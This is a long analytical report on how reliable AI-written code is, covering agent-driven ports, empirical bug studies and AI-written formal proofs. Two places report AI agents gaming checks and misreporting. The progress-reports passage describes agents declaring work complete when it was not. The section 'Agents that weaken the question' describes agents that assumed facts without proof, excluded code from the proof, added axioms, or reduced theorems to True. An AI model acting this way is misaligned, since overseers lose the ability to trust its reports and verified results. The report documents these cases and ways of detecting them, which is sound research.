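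Agents have even more to work from when they port a program, which means translating it into another programming language, because they can read the original code. The largest published example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Bun's creator Jarred Sumner, describes how agents translated 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

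Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, tried them on three files, and then had up to 64 agents work at once. At least two other agents reviewed the code each agent wrote. The reviewers saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to find out why it was wrong. When the same mistake kept coming up, Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

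Bun already had an unusually large test suite, with about 60,000 tests that make nearly 1.4 million checks on Linux alone. Bun's developers had written the tests in TypeScript, so the same ones could run on the old and new versions. The new version passed them all on every platform before it replaced the old code, and Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.

Users and developers nevertheless found 19 regressions by early July, all since fixed. Many came from code that looks the same in the two languages but works differently. For example, Zig's `assert` runs the code inside it in every build, while Rust's `debug_assert!` runs it only in debug builds, not in the release builds that users receive. One `debug_assert!` contained a call that added a file to a list, so the feature that needed the list worked in debug builds but broke in release builds.

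Another regression occurred because an agent had used a placeholder value of 64 where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed.

The Rust version had about 780,000 lines by July, so 19 regressions come to about 0.024 per thousand lines. Among the figures for human-written software, only the Space Shuttle's is lower. But the regressions are only the new bugs, and the port also inherited old ones. The crash over file names, for example, involved a mistake that the agents had copied from the Zig code. The planned release fixes 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig version. The regression count also covers less than two months of use.

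*How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a second port, in which Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic Labs, had agents translate an internal tool from Python into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. The tool had no test suite that could run on both versions, so Claude wrote a script that ran each version through seven realistic scenarios and compared the results. After the new version passed all seven, Claude designed a larger set of tests and ran it for four nights, fixing what broke. These tests uncovered small problems that the seven scenarios had missed.

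### Testing code that nobody has read

In all these projects, the agents wrote code faster than anyone could read it closely, so the developers depended heavily on tests. The agents also had something reliable to compare their work with, such as GCC, a detailed manual or an older version of the program.

The bugs that survived mostly involved cases the tests didn't cover: invalid C programs, unusual mixtures of number types, options nobody had tried, and differences between debug and release builds. This is partly unavoidable, since bugs that tests catch normally get fixed before release. But the failure of `make` shows how much can go untested when agents write the tests themselves.

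In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Dan Luu, a programmer who has used agents heavily, recommends relying on randomly generated tests. Luu spent a decade at Centaur, a small company that designed processors. About 1,000 machines there ran tests for some 20 designers and 20 test engineers. Four fifths of the machines generated and ran new tests, while the rest repeated old ones. Engineers wrote almost no tests by hand and didn't normally review each other's code. Luu says the company shipped less than one significant user-visible bug a year.

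The reasoning is that a thousand different tests are more likely to find a new bug than one test run a thousand times. Processors have unusually exact specifications, which may make such testing easier than it would be for a typical application. Luu reports that the method has since worked on every kind of software that people said it wouldn't suit, but this is one programmer's experience, not a controlled comparison.

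Current agents need guidance to test this way. Luu finds that people who care about testing rate the tests models write by default from worthless to marginally useful. The compiler engineer Em Chu describes them as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". As of June 2026, a fuzzer written by a model would find real bugs in most projects within minutes, but would miss basic kinds of input that even a hasty human tester would include.

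A fixed set of tests is not enough if agents are making hundreds of changes a day, because anything the tests don't protect soon gets worse. Luu has not found a way for agents to discover all the gaps in the tests by themselves. Feedback has to come from a person who checks in occasionally or from real use, ideally with each change released to a small share of users first. One of Luu's systems turns customers' complaints into proposed fixes and tries to add tests that would have caught the bugs.

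Agents' progress reports are poor evidence that the work is finished. Shafique found agents declaring features complete when they had written only part of them, or falsely claiming they had permission to skip a feature. *Between the Commits* (2026), which examined a program written entirely by AI, found at least one inaccuracy in roughly one in every four or five of Claude's responses. Claude was right 94.3% of the time when it reported or verified a fact, but only 79.4% of the time when it proposed a design fix.

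In the same study, 14.3% of the programming steps checked introduced an error, and tests built by the AI caught these errors before the code was saved to the project. This supports letting agents test their own work as a first filter, but it gives little information about mistakes shared by the code and the tests.

One remedy is to make agents run code instead of giving an opinion. Agents that Luu asked to explain when a bug had first appeared were wrong perhaps half the time, and requiring them to check their explanations by running the code removed most of the errors. Anthropic also recommends checking, before a port begins, that the tests pass on the original program and fail on a deliberately broken copy. This is fault seeding on a small scale, and a stricter version might have exposed the tests that did not check what an option in `less` did.

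### Failures that nobody publishes

Developers choose which projects to write about. Anthropic mentions that its developers ported ten packages in one month, but describes only two. It presents the ease of giving up as an advantage of using agents, since at worst the developer deletes the new code and tries again. A failure like that leaves no public trace. Krieger threw away all the output from two runs, improving the rules each time, and kept the third. This was a sensible way to work, but measuring how reliably agents write large programs would require counting every attempt.

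Carlini is more open about failures, reporting that earlier Claude 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. This suggests that success depended on a very recent improvement in the models, and that a high test score had already been misleading once.

Carlini, Sumner and Krieger all work for Anthropic, which sells the models they used. This matters less for the compiler, because Regehr and others could test the published code without relying on Carlini's account. No outsider has published a comparable check of Krieger's port.

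None of the cases shows how many bugs people would have left in the same job. Sumner estimates that porting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, but nobody knows how many regressions they would have introduced. Shafique's study has human-written programs to compare with, but people have been using and repairing some of them for decades. A team writing `make` from its manual today might also forget important features.

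Bug counts also depend on how hard someone has searched, and Anthropic gives no count for Krieger's port. User complaints are an incomplete substitute. Luu compared major incidents at one company with the support requests they produced and found that there were typically about 200 affected users for each request. Luu expects the ratio to be far higher for minor bugs.

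## Bugs in AI-written code that people use

Researchers can study AI-written code in use even when developers don't publish their failures, because open-source projects keep a public record of every change and some companies share their internal records. These records rarely contain a usable bug count, so most studies count something related, such as warnings from an automatic checker, changes that developers later undo, or corrections that reviewers request.

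### Before and after adopting AI

The most careful studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose projects that adopt an AI tool go from 100 warnings to 150, while similar projects without it go from 100 to 120. The adopters would presumably have reached 120 anyway, so the method attributes the other 30 to the tool, an increase of 25% over the expected 120. This works only if warnings would have changed in the same way in both groups without the tool.

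*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the AI code editor Cursor. The researchers found 806 open-source projects whose files showed when somebody had started using Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, and matched them with 1,380 similar projects that showed no sign of it. Each month they ran a static analysis tool that counted possible problems with reliability, security and maintainability, and scored the code's complexity, or how hard it is to follow.

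*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) did the same for coding agents that submit whole changes by themselves. It separated 401 projects with no trace of an earlier AI tool from 117 that had already used an AI editor. Figures in brackets are too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agents as the first AI tool | Agents after an AI editor |
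|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +29% | +77% | (−6%) |
| Static analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | (+19%) |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |
| Share of duplicated lines | (+7%) | (+8%) | (−1%) |

Cursor users wrote code much faster for only about two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained. The effects on quality were stronger in projects where Cursor users made most of the changes, which supports the idea that Cursor caused them.

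A warning is not a confirmed bug, and larger programs have more warnings. In a second analysis, which followed how size, speed and quality affect each other over time, the size of the code explained most of the rise in warnings. Cursor itself had no measurable effect on warnings in that analysis, though it still raised complexity by about 9%. The study is therefore stronger evidence that Cursor increased the amount of code than that it increased the number of warnings per line. This is uncertain, however, because the first analysis also adjusted for size and still found the 30% rise.

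The last column of the table is a stronger hint of worse code per line, since complexity rose in projects that weren't adding code any faster. But those projects were already becoming more complex than their comparison group two months before they adopted agents, and the comparison group had only 73 projects.

Many open-source projects have few people to review code. The typical Cursor project had three contributors. Companies usually have more reviewers, and Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied more than 700 companies. Their data cover 300 million work events, such as submitted changes, from 2021 to March 2026 (UA.News, *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*). They dated each company's adoption of AI from direct measurements of use and activity on GitHub, where many developers store their code (TecnoAndroid, *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*).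 They then compared companies that adopted AI at different times.

After a company introduced agents, its developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes, but they completed no more of the tasks and features the company tracked. Changes took 49% longer to reach the product after submission. Reviewers left 35% more comments on each change, and the share of changes they sent back for correction nearly doubled.

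Longer changes can explain little of that doubling. The number of lines rose 30% and the number of changes rose 23%, so the average change was only about 6% longer. Either the code contained more to object to per line, or reviewers became stricter. Some objections were presumably about style, as in METR's study of maintainers. AI reviewers also wrote 23.3% of the comments. If they had written none before, comments from people per change rose by only about 4%.

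Mistakes that reviewers send back don't reach users, so these figures describe the code agents submit better than the code companies ship. In its summary of an earlier version of the study, which covered 500 companies, Jellyfish wrote that code quality "doesn't seem to be suffering". Jellyfish supplied the data and sells analytics to companies adopting AI tools, so it benefits if they regard adoption as a success.

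### AI changes compared with human ones

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports some of the best results for AI. It compares 33,596 changes by five commercial agents with 4,027 by people, all submitted to popular open-source projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Kraishan checked the accepted changes for signs that developers had reverted (undone) them within 90 days.

| Author of the change | Typical length in lines (median) | Reverted within 90 days |
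|---|---|---|
| People | 52 | 11.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 11.4% |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 61 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed clearly from people. Codex's changes were reverted about half as often as people's, even though they were slightly longer. Changes by agents were also less likely to contain a suspicious security pattern, such as a password written into the code (2.9% against 4.6%), but the number of these patterns per line was about the same. None of the five agents' changes needed measurably more follow-up work per line than people's.

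These results seriously challenge the view that AI-written code is generally worse, but they have weaknesses. People may have given the agents easier tasks. Only 9,750 of the agents' changes came from the 810 projects that supplied the human changes, so differences between projects may explain some of the results. Kraishan identified reverts from the descriptions of later changes to the same file, so the count may include reverts of someone else's work.

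Other comparisons also find little or no harm. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) cites an experiment with 151 professional developers, in which independent developers later extended code written with and without AI. The researchers found no significant difference in maintainability between the two. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) lists a study of 4.9 million monthly project records in which GitHub Copilot raised contributions by 5.9% and had no measurable effect on code quality.

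*When Review Alone No Longer Scales* also cites a less favorable study of 302,600 AI-written changes, which found that the quality problems those changes introduced persist and accumulate. Problems in human-written code accumulate too, so the experiment is a better guide to the difference AI makes, although it measured maintainability, not bugs.

### Applications built for inspection

The security company Theori had agents running on five models from Anthropic and OpenAI build 28 applications, then searched them for flaws. Some applications started from a written specification, some from a casual prompt, and some from an old program written in PHP. Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* reports that Theori's scanner raised 8,827 alarms. The company merged the duplicates and tried to build a working attack for each remaining alarm, which left 434 confirmed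 flaws, about 15 per application.

Theori sells the security-testing platform it used, so it benefits when AI-written code looks dangerous. But a working attack is much better evidence than a warning, and some results favor AI. Theori expected many injection flaws, in which an attacker types a command into a form and the program runs it. It found very few, because the models used safe methods without being told to.

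The most common flaws, at 21%, let an attacker overload the program, for example by requesting an unlimited number of records at once. Theori's technology chief, Andrew Wesie, points out that preventing this requires knowing how many requests the service should handle, which often isn't in the code. If it isn't in the specification either, a strict judge might not count the flaw as a bug, even though an attacker can still use it to take the service down.

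Exposed secrets, such as keys written into the code, made up nearly half of the critical findings. Kraishan found the opposite pattern in open-source projects, where hardcoded passwords and keys were rarer in agents' changes than in people's. The two results can both be right, because one exposed key is enough to compromise an application, and someone reviewing a change to a popular project may well notice an exposed key.

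DryRun Security, which sells a code scanner, gave three agents two applications to build, a website for tracking children's allergies and an online racing game. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They worked from realistic product specifications with no security instructions. DryRun's scanner found at least one flaw in 26 of the 30 changes they submitted, and a total of 143 issues, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*.

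The six finished programs had a net increase of 26 issues, far below 143. The three websites each started with 9 issues and ended with 13, 11 and, for Codex, 8. The three games started with none and ended with 8, 7 and 6. The agents may have fixed many flaws as they worked, or the scans may have counted some flaws more than once.

Neither company had people build the same applications, so the inspections can't show whether AI does worse than human programmers. They are more useful for showing which kinds of bug remain in the code.

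### Rules that must hold everywhere

In Theori's small applications, 11% of the findings were access-control flaws that let users reach data they had no permission to see. In a large content management system that the agents had rewritten from PHP, the share was 28%.

An injection flaw can usually be fixed by changing the one line that contains the mistake. But a rule such as "customers may see only their own orders" has to hold at every endpoint, or address where the program accepts requests. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of omitting the check at each endpoint, a program with 10 endpoints has about a 10% chance of at least one missing check, and a program with 300 has a 95% chance.

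This explains why large programs have access-control gaps, but not why those gaps make up a larger share of their flaws. Other flaws also increase with program size, so access-control gaps must increase faster. One possible reason is that the number of permissions can grow faster than the program. An agent has 30 combinations to get right with 3 kinds of user and 10 kinds of record, but 500 with 10 kinds of user and 50 kinds of record. Another possible reason is that an agent can read all of a small program before adding to it, but in a large one it may never open the file that shows how the access check works.

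Theori's figures can't show how much of the increase comes from size alone, because the large program was also a rewrite and the agents may have copied gaps from the original.

Programmers often handle this problem by putting a check in one component that every request passes through. The agent writes the check once but must connect the component everywhere requests arrive. In DryRun's racing game, all three agents wrote a correct login check for ordinary requests but failed to connect it to the channel that carries live multiplayer messages. Every program also contained code to limit repeated requests, and no agent had connected that either. Each component could pass its own tests, and only a test that sends requests to the whole running program would expose the missing connection.

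If such mistakes increase faster than the number of lines, the defect density of small AI-written programs will underestimate that of programs with 10,000 lines or more.

### Surveys and outages

Surveys cover many companies, but they mostly record what managers and developers believe. In a New Relic survey, technology leaders rated AI-written code above their own staff's code at review. Once in use, the AI-written code had nearly twice as many critical problems as peer-reviewed human code, according to Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*. New Relic, which sells software for monitoring programs in use, concludes from the survey that such monitoring is essential.

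Even if the leaders' estimates are accurate, the comparison is unfair to AI. Most of the teams said they often ship AI-written code without checking it line by line, while the human code had been through review. Also, if the survey compared total problems and AI wrote two thirds of the code, twice as many problems in the AI code would mean the same number per line.

A survey for Undo found that coding agents had moved the main bottleneck from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. According to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), the independent research firm Coleman Parkes conducted the survey, but Undo stands to gain from the result because it sells tools for tracing the causes of software failures.

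However, *Evolving with AI* (2026) found no upward trend in debugging in the logs of developers who used AI, although non-users gradually debugged less. About 48% of the developers surveyed thought AI had improved the quality of their code, and about 10% thought AI had worsened it.

Qodo, which sells AI tools for checking code, reports in *The AI Coding Paradox* that 89% of surveyed organizations have had at least one AI-related incident in software that was in use. This figure is weak evidence about quality, because if only one change in a thousand caused an incident, a company that made 2,200 changes would still have an 89% chance of at least one. The largest companies in the survey had the highest rate of outages, as one would expect if they also ship the most code.

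The best-known incidents are outages at Amazon's online store in early 2026. Futurism, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Amazon's leaders called a large group of engineers to a meeting and said that AI-assisted changes may have been a "contributing factor". Junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for such changes. Amazon evidently considered the risk serious. But the outages don't show that AI-assisted changes fail more often than others, because we would need to know how many changes of each kind Amazon made and how many of each failed.

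### More bugs per line, or more lines

ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws* reports that CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, found 10.83 issues per AI-written change and 6.45 per human-written one, a difference of 68%. If the AI changes were also 68% longer, both groups would have the same number of issues per line. In Kraishan's data, the typical change by most agents was 17% to 85% longer than a human one, and Claude Code's was nearly ten times as long. CodeRabbit's result could therefore reflect worse code, longer changes or both.

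ITPro also cites figures from Cortex, another company that sells software to engineering teams. Developers submitted 20% more changes each, and incidents per change rose by about 23%, so incidents per developer rose by nearly half. Longer changes or weaker review could explain the rise in incidents per change, but more changes alone can't.

Users may notice more bugs even if the number per line stays the same. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. IT Brew reports that agents working alongside developers increased the lines of code by 741% but the number of software releases by only 20%, or about seven times as many lines per release. If all that code reached users with the usual number of bugs per line, each release would contain about seven times as many new bugs. But developers probably throw much of it away.

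Differences between developers can also be mistaken for differences between AI and people. *AI and jobs* notes that junior developers have been especially quick to adopt AI tools, so a company that compares AI-assisted code with the rest may partly be comparing juniors with seniors. Difference-in-differences studies reduce this problem by following the same projects or companies over time, but the developers in them can still change.

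The comparison depends on how well the code is reviewed. Companies that release AI-written code without reading it will let through bugs that review would have caught. In the 700-firm study, the share of employees who review code rose by 14% while the amount of code rose by 30%, so each reviewer had about 14% more to read. AI reviewers can help, but they miss many bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) gave review agents changes with known bugs. The agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%, and they rarely ran the code. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code described what the condition was supposed to do.

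On the other hand, reviewers who distrust AI will find more wrong with its code. One developer in *Evolving with AI* said they were "more paranoid" about anything AI had done. Developers also check newer code with better bug-finding tools than they had when the older defect densities for human-written code were measured.

All these figures come from older models, so they are an uncertain guide to current AI. In 2024, when AI coding tools were still mostly autocomplete, the analytics company Uplevel reported 41% more bugs after developers got access to GitHub Copilot, according to BetaNews' *GenAI tools don't increase coding efficiency* (2024). The Cursor study's data end in August 2025 and the 700-firm study's in March 2026, both before the release of the models that lead the coding benchmarks in late 2026. Some delay is unavoidable because some bugs appear only after months of use.

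## Proof instead of testing: verified software by people and by AI

Formal verification can show, within limits, that a 10,000-line program has no bugs, which testing can't do. It uses a machine-checked mathematical proof that the program meets a formal specification for every input. For decades, these proofs took so much skilled labor that few programs had one. In 2026, AI agents began to write them for programs of thousands of lines.

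### Proving that a function sorts

Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers from smallest to largest. One obvious formal specification is that no number in the output may be larger than the next one. If the output *ys* has *n* numbers, then *ys*[*i*] ≤ *ys*[*i* + 1] for every *i* from 0 to *n* − 2. This Python function meets that specification:

```
def sort(xs):
    return xs[:1] * len(xs)
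```

It repeats the first number until the list is full, so 3, 1, 2 becomes 3, 3, 3. The function is useless, but a proof that it meets the specification is valid, and a computer would accept it. Requiring the output to be as long as the input, or to contain only numbers from the input, doesn't help, because 3, 3, 3 meets both conditions. The specification must also require the output to have the *same elements* as the input, meaning that each value occurs equally often in both. The output 3, 3, 3 fails this because the input had only one 3.

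This function meets the full specification:

```
def insert(x, ys):
    if not ys or x <= ys[0]:
        return [x] + ys
    return [ys[0]] + insert(x, ys[1:])

def sort(xs):
    if not xs:
        return []
    return insert(xs[0], sort(xs[1:]))
```

`sort` sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, and then uses `insert` to put the first number in its correct position. The proof uses induction. It shows that `sort` works on an empty list, and that if it works on lists of any given length, it also works on lists with one more number.

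The proof starts with `insert`, assuming *ys* is already sorted. If *ys* is empty or *x* is no larger than its first number, *x* belongs at the front. Otherwise the first number stays at the front and `insert` puts *x* into the rest, which is a shorter list. Assuming `insert` works on shorter lists, the result is sorted. The number at the front is no larger than anything behind it, so the whole list is sorted. `insert` also never drops or copies a number. Therefore, if `sort` works on the rest of a list, it works on the whole list. An empty list needs no sorting, so `sort` works on lists of every length.

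People make mistakes in such arguments, so in formal verification a computer checks each step. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that the checker can be a small program because it only has to apply the rules of logic and doesn't have to find the proof. Verification also gets around Rice's theorem this way, because the checker receives a proof along with the program. The proof can come from a careful mathematician or from a language model that is often wrong, since the checker rejects bad proofs from either.

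*AlgoVeri* (2026) divides the tools into two families. In Dafny and Verus, the programmer adds hints to the code, such as a condition that holds on every pass through a loop, and an automatic solver tries to complete the proof. In Lean, the programmer writes commands that build the proof step by step. Two older tools, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq), also work this way.

### seL4

The best-known verified program, seL4, is close to the length Marcus chose, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that leaves most services to ordinary programs. In 2009 its developers proved that the C code always behaves as an abstract specification of the kernel requires, which also rules out crashes and unsafe operations.

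According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 lines of C and left out the assembly code and 1,200 lines that run when the machine starts. People wrote the 200,000 lines of proof by hand. Design, documentation, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years, some of which went into new research and tools. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) puts the proof alone at 20 person-years, or half a working day per line of code.

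The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe later proofs that removed some of these assumptions. One shows that the compiled kernel matches the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. Another shows that the kernel enforces its rules on who may access what.

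People could therefore write thousands of lines of code that fully matched a formal specification more than a decade before Marcus's letter. Few have done it since, which *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes more to the effort of writing proofs by hand than to any limit of the theory. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023), a survey of verified systems in real use, found considerable disagreement about whether the approach is practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects.

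### Looking for bugs in verified programs

Researchers have tested verified programs to check whether they behave as proved. One was CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the original C program does. They tested it with programs generated by Csmith, which later exposed bugs in Claude's C compiler. *Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers* (2011) reports that Csmith revealed more than 325 previously unknown bugs in various compilers over three years. Every compiler in the study crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

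The researchers also found bugs in CompCert, but the ones that made it produce wrong code were in parts its developers had not proved. By the time the researchers finished the paper, they could no longer find any input that made the latest version of CompCert generate wrong code.

Distributed systems, which run on several computers at once, gave a similar result. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs, many serious enough to crash servers or return incorrect results. According to the paper, as quoted by Faria (2017) in a mailing-list post, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, the bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools, and the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects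 a verified program to the outside world. The researchers found none in the proved protocols themselves in more than eight months of searching.

These are good results for proof, but they make the unproved code important. In 2009, seL4 had 1,800 unproved lines. At one bug per thousand lines, a fairly good rate for human code, the chance that those lines had no bugs would have been about one in six, even if the other 7,500 lines were perfect.

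### Benchmarks for AI-written proofs

In "vericoding", a language model writes a program and a proof that the program meets a given formal specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 specifications for this task in *A benchmark for vericoding*.

| Tool | Specifications | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

Dafny's solver finds much of the proof by itself, which probably explains a good part of its lead over Lean, though the sets of problems also differed. On the easier task of verification alone, language models' success rate in Dafny had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

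*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a newer and more demanding benchmark, contains 43 software projects in Lean, based on real ones, with a total of 743 functions and 2,705 specifications. The agent has to write all the functions in a project and prove that they meet every specification. The best agent completed 27 of the 43 projects (63%). Whole projects should be harder than single functions, so the 27% for Lean in the table is almost certainly out of date, although the 2025 models worked on different problems and without an agent's tools.

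The projects in Vero are still small, with 17 functions on average. Ten were too hard for every agent, whether or not it received working code to start from. Agents tended to work on each specification separately, but the harder projects needed a library of shared intermediate results. In some projects, it helped to let agents write the code themselves, because they could choose a simpler method that was easier to prove. In others, an agent rewrote one function and broke the proofs of several more.

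### The largest examples

Three projects from the second half of 2026 are far larger. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write security software and prove properties of it. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) had agents prove that an existing operating-system kernel, xv6, is correct. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents translate CompCert and its proof from Rocq into Lean.

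| | Security software | xv6 | CompCert4Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the program | AI, except for 1,800 lines | People | AI, from a human original |
| Program | 77,700 lines of Ada/SPARK | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 391,963 lines of Lean, including proofs |
| Proof | 49,280 obligations | 1.27 million lines by agents | 4,908 obligations |
| Human help | Direction and review | 6,058 prompts | 1,071 messages |
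| Time | About 16 hours of supervision for three components | 102 days | About six weeks |
| Cost | €150 for the same three components | Under $3,000 in subscriptions, plus rented computers | 83.5 billion tokens |

A proof obligation is one statement that the tool must prove. Many of Philipp's are small, such as the claim that an addition cannot overflow, while many in CompCert4Lean are whole theorems, so the two counts aren't comparable.

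Philipp's collection has the most new code. Two of its parts exceed 10,000 lines on their own: a 17,300-line authority for issuing security certificates, and a 15,000-line chat client with its encrypted connection. For most of the collection, the proof shows only that certain errors, such as reading past the end of a list, never happen while the program runs. The function that turns 3, 1, 2 into 3, 3, 3 could pass that check. Philipp's agents proved full correctness only for some simpler components, including the widely used AES cipher.

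The xv6 proof is much stronger. xv6 is a small Unix-like system for teaching, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the machine code that the processor runs, so the proof doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. It covers eight processor cores working at once, devices that write directly to memory, and power failures at any moment. seL4's proof covered a single core and left such devices out. The xv6 proof also covers a few user programs. For example, if somebody types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a listed set of errors.

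Two people directed this work for 102 days, while seL4 took 25 person-years. The comparison overstates the agents' contribution, because xv6 already existed and the two researchers could build on years of other people's theory. The researchers also had to supply much of the design. They wrote 160,000 words of prompts, and found the agents poor at inventing useful abstractions and at deciding which part of a concurrent program should control which data. Without guidance, agents sometimes spent days adding lemmas without getting any closer to a proof.

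While proving xv6, the researchers found ten bugs in the kernel, or 1.5 per thousand lines, and one in the search program `grep`. One kernel bug meant that two processes could interfere with each other between releasing one lock and taking another, and a file's record on the disk would stay lost until the next restart. A tester would have needed very lucky timing to catch it. The bug count is unusually thorough for human-written code, because the finished proof rules out further bugs that break the theorem.

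People spent three person-years over five years on the first verified version of CompCert. The agents translated the current version, which is several times larger, for CompCert4Lean. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction, but the agents had the original's design, specification and proofs to follow.

To check that the translation was faithful, Wang and colleagues ran the two compilers on more than 18,800 programs. The intermediate code was identical at all nine stages they compared. Claude's C compiler, which had no correctness proof, had miscompiled one in seven of Regehr's Csmith programs.

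In February 2026, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* asked whether AI could prove Claude's compiler correct, and answered "Not yet". Nobody has published a proof for that compiler, but CompCert4Lean shows that AI agents can now produce a C compiler with a proof of correctness when they have an existing proven compiler to copy.

Agents have also completed smaller projects with less existing work to copy. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, had Claude Code prove one stage of a compiler correct in about 96 hours, using an expert proof of a related stage as a template. Its proof was 7,800 lines long, while the template was 5,300 lines and had taken the experts several months. De Moura (2026), in *Lean for AI, AI for Lean*, reports that in one weekend ten agents wrote a small programming language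 and 52 theorems about it, 7,400 lines in all. De Moura, the chief architect of the organization that develops Lean, didn't write any of it.

None of these projects quite meets Marcus's description. Philipp's agents wrote long new programs but mostly proved that certain errors were absent. CompCert4Lean has the full proof but copies a human design.

### Keeping the proof when the program changes

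A proof applies to one exact version of a program, so changing verified software used to take a lot of work. Because the xv6 proof is about machine code, even a small edit to the C code moves addresses throughout the kernel and invalidates many steps of the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the proof to a new version of the code 26 times. The typical update took an agent 35 minutes and two human prompts, and the longest took about 12 hours.

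Agents can also improve a verified program without losing its proof. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to make the programs compiled by CompCert4Lean run faster. Without human help, it added three optimizations with proofs, and the compiled programs took 11.7% less time to run than those from the original CompCert. One of the three, a form of instruction scheduling, reorders machine instructions to suit the processor. Optimizations are a common source of silent errors in ordinary compilers, but the theorem about the whole compiler still held after these were added.

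This is an advantage over testing. When Carlini's agents added features to their compiler, they often broke code that had worked, and only the tests could reveal it. A broken proof shows up the next time anyone runs the checker.

### Agents that weaken the question

An agent that cannot prove a statement can sometimes replace it with an easier one. In Philipp's project, an agent wrote `pragma Assume`, an instruction to accept a fact without proof, wherever it got stuck, and then reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded whole sections of code from the proof instead. This has the same effect but is harder to ban, because there are good reasons to exclude some sections.

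On xv6, an agent struggled to verify a function that allocates files. It first changed the kernel's code to make the proof easier, and later added a new axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. The function could not be proved correct because of a bug elsewhere in the kernel, which the agent hadn't noticed.

The agents on CompCert4Lean did something similar on a large scale. The first review of their translation found that they had reduced the statements of 1,091 theorems to `True`. The code still compiled without errors because `True` is trivial to prove.

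People can catch the crude versions of this automatically. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had a program list every axiom behind the main theorem, and Vero rejects any proof that uses an axiom not on an approved list. Weakened theorems are harder to detect because they are valid theorems that don't state the intended property. Wang and colleagues used about 59% of their tokens to review and repair definitions and statements, more than twice as many as they used for the main proof stage.

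A theorem can also be vacuous for subtler reasons. Late in the xv6 project, the researchers asked an agent whether all the work was finished. It replied that the proof of crash safety was vacuous because it assumed every restart began with a brand-new disk. An earlier agent had noted this in a long design document, but neither researcher had read that far.

### Bugs that a proof doesn't reach

lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that a general-purpose AI translated into Lean, shows what can go wrong around a correct proof. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presents its main theorem: for any data smaller than a gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing returns exactly the original, at every compression level.

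A programmer then spent a weekend having a Claude agent attack the library with fuzzers. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a bug in a part that had no specification, where a certain input could make the program unusable. It also found a serious memory bug in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

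The theorem is also weaker than it looks, because it doesn't require the compressed output to be smaller than the input or to be in a format that other programs can read. A compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it. lean-zip also passed zlib's test suite, which is better evidence that its output meets both conditions.

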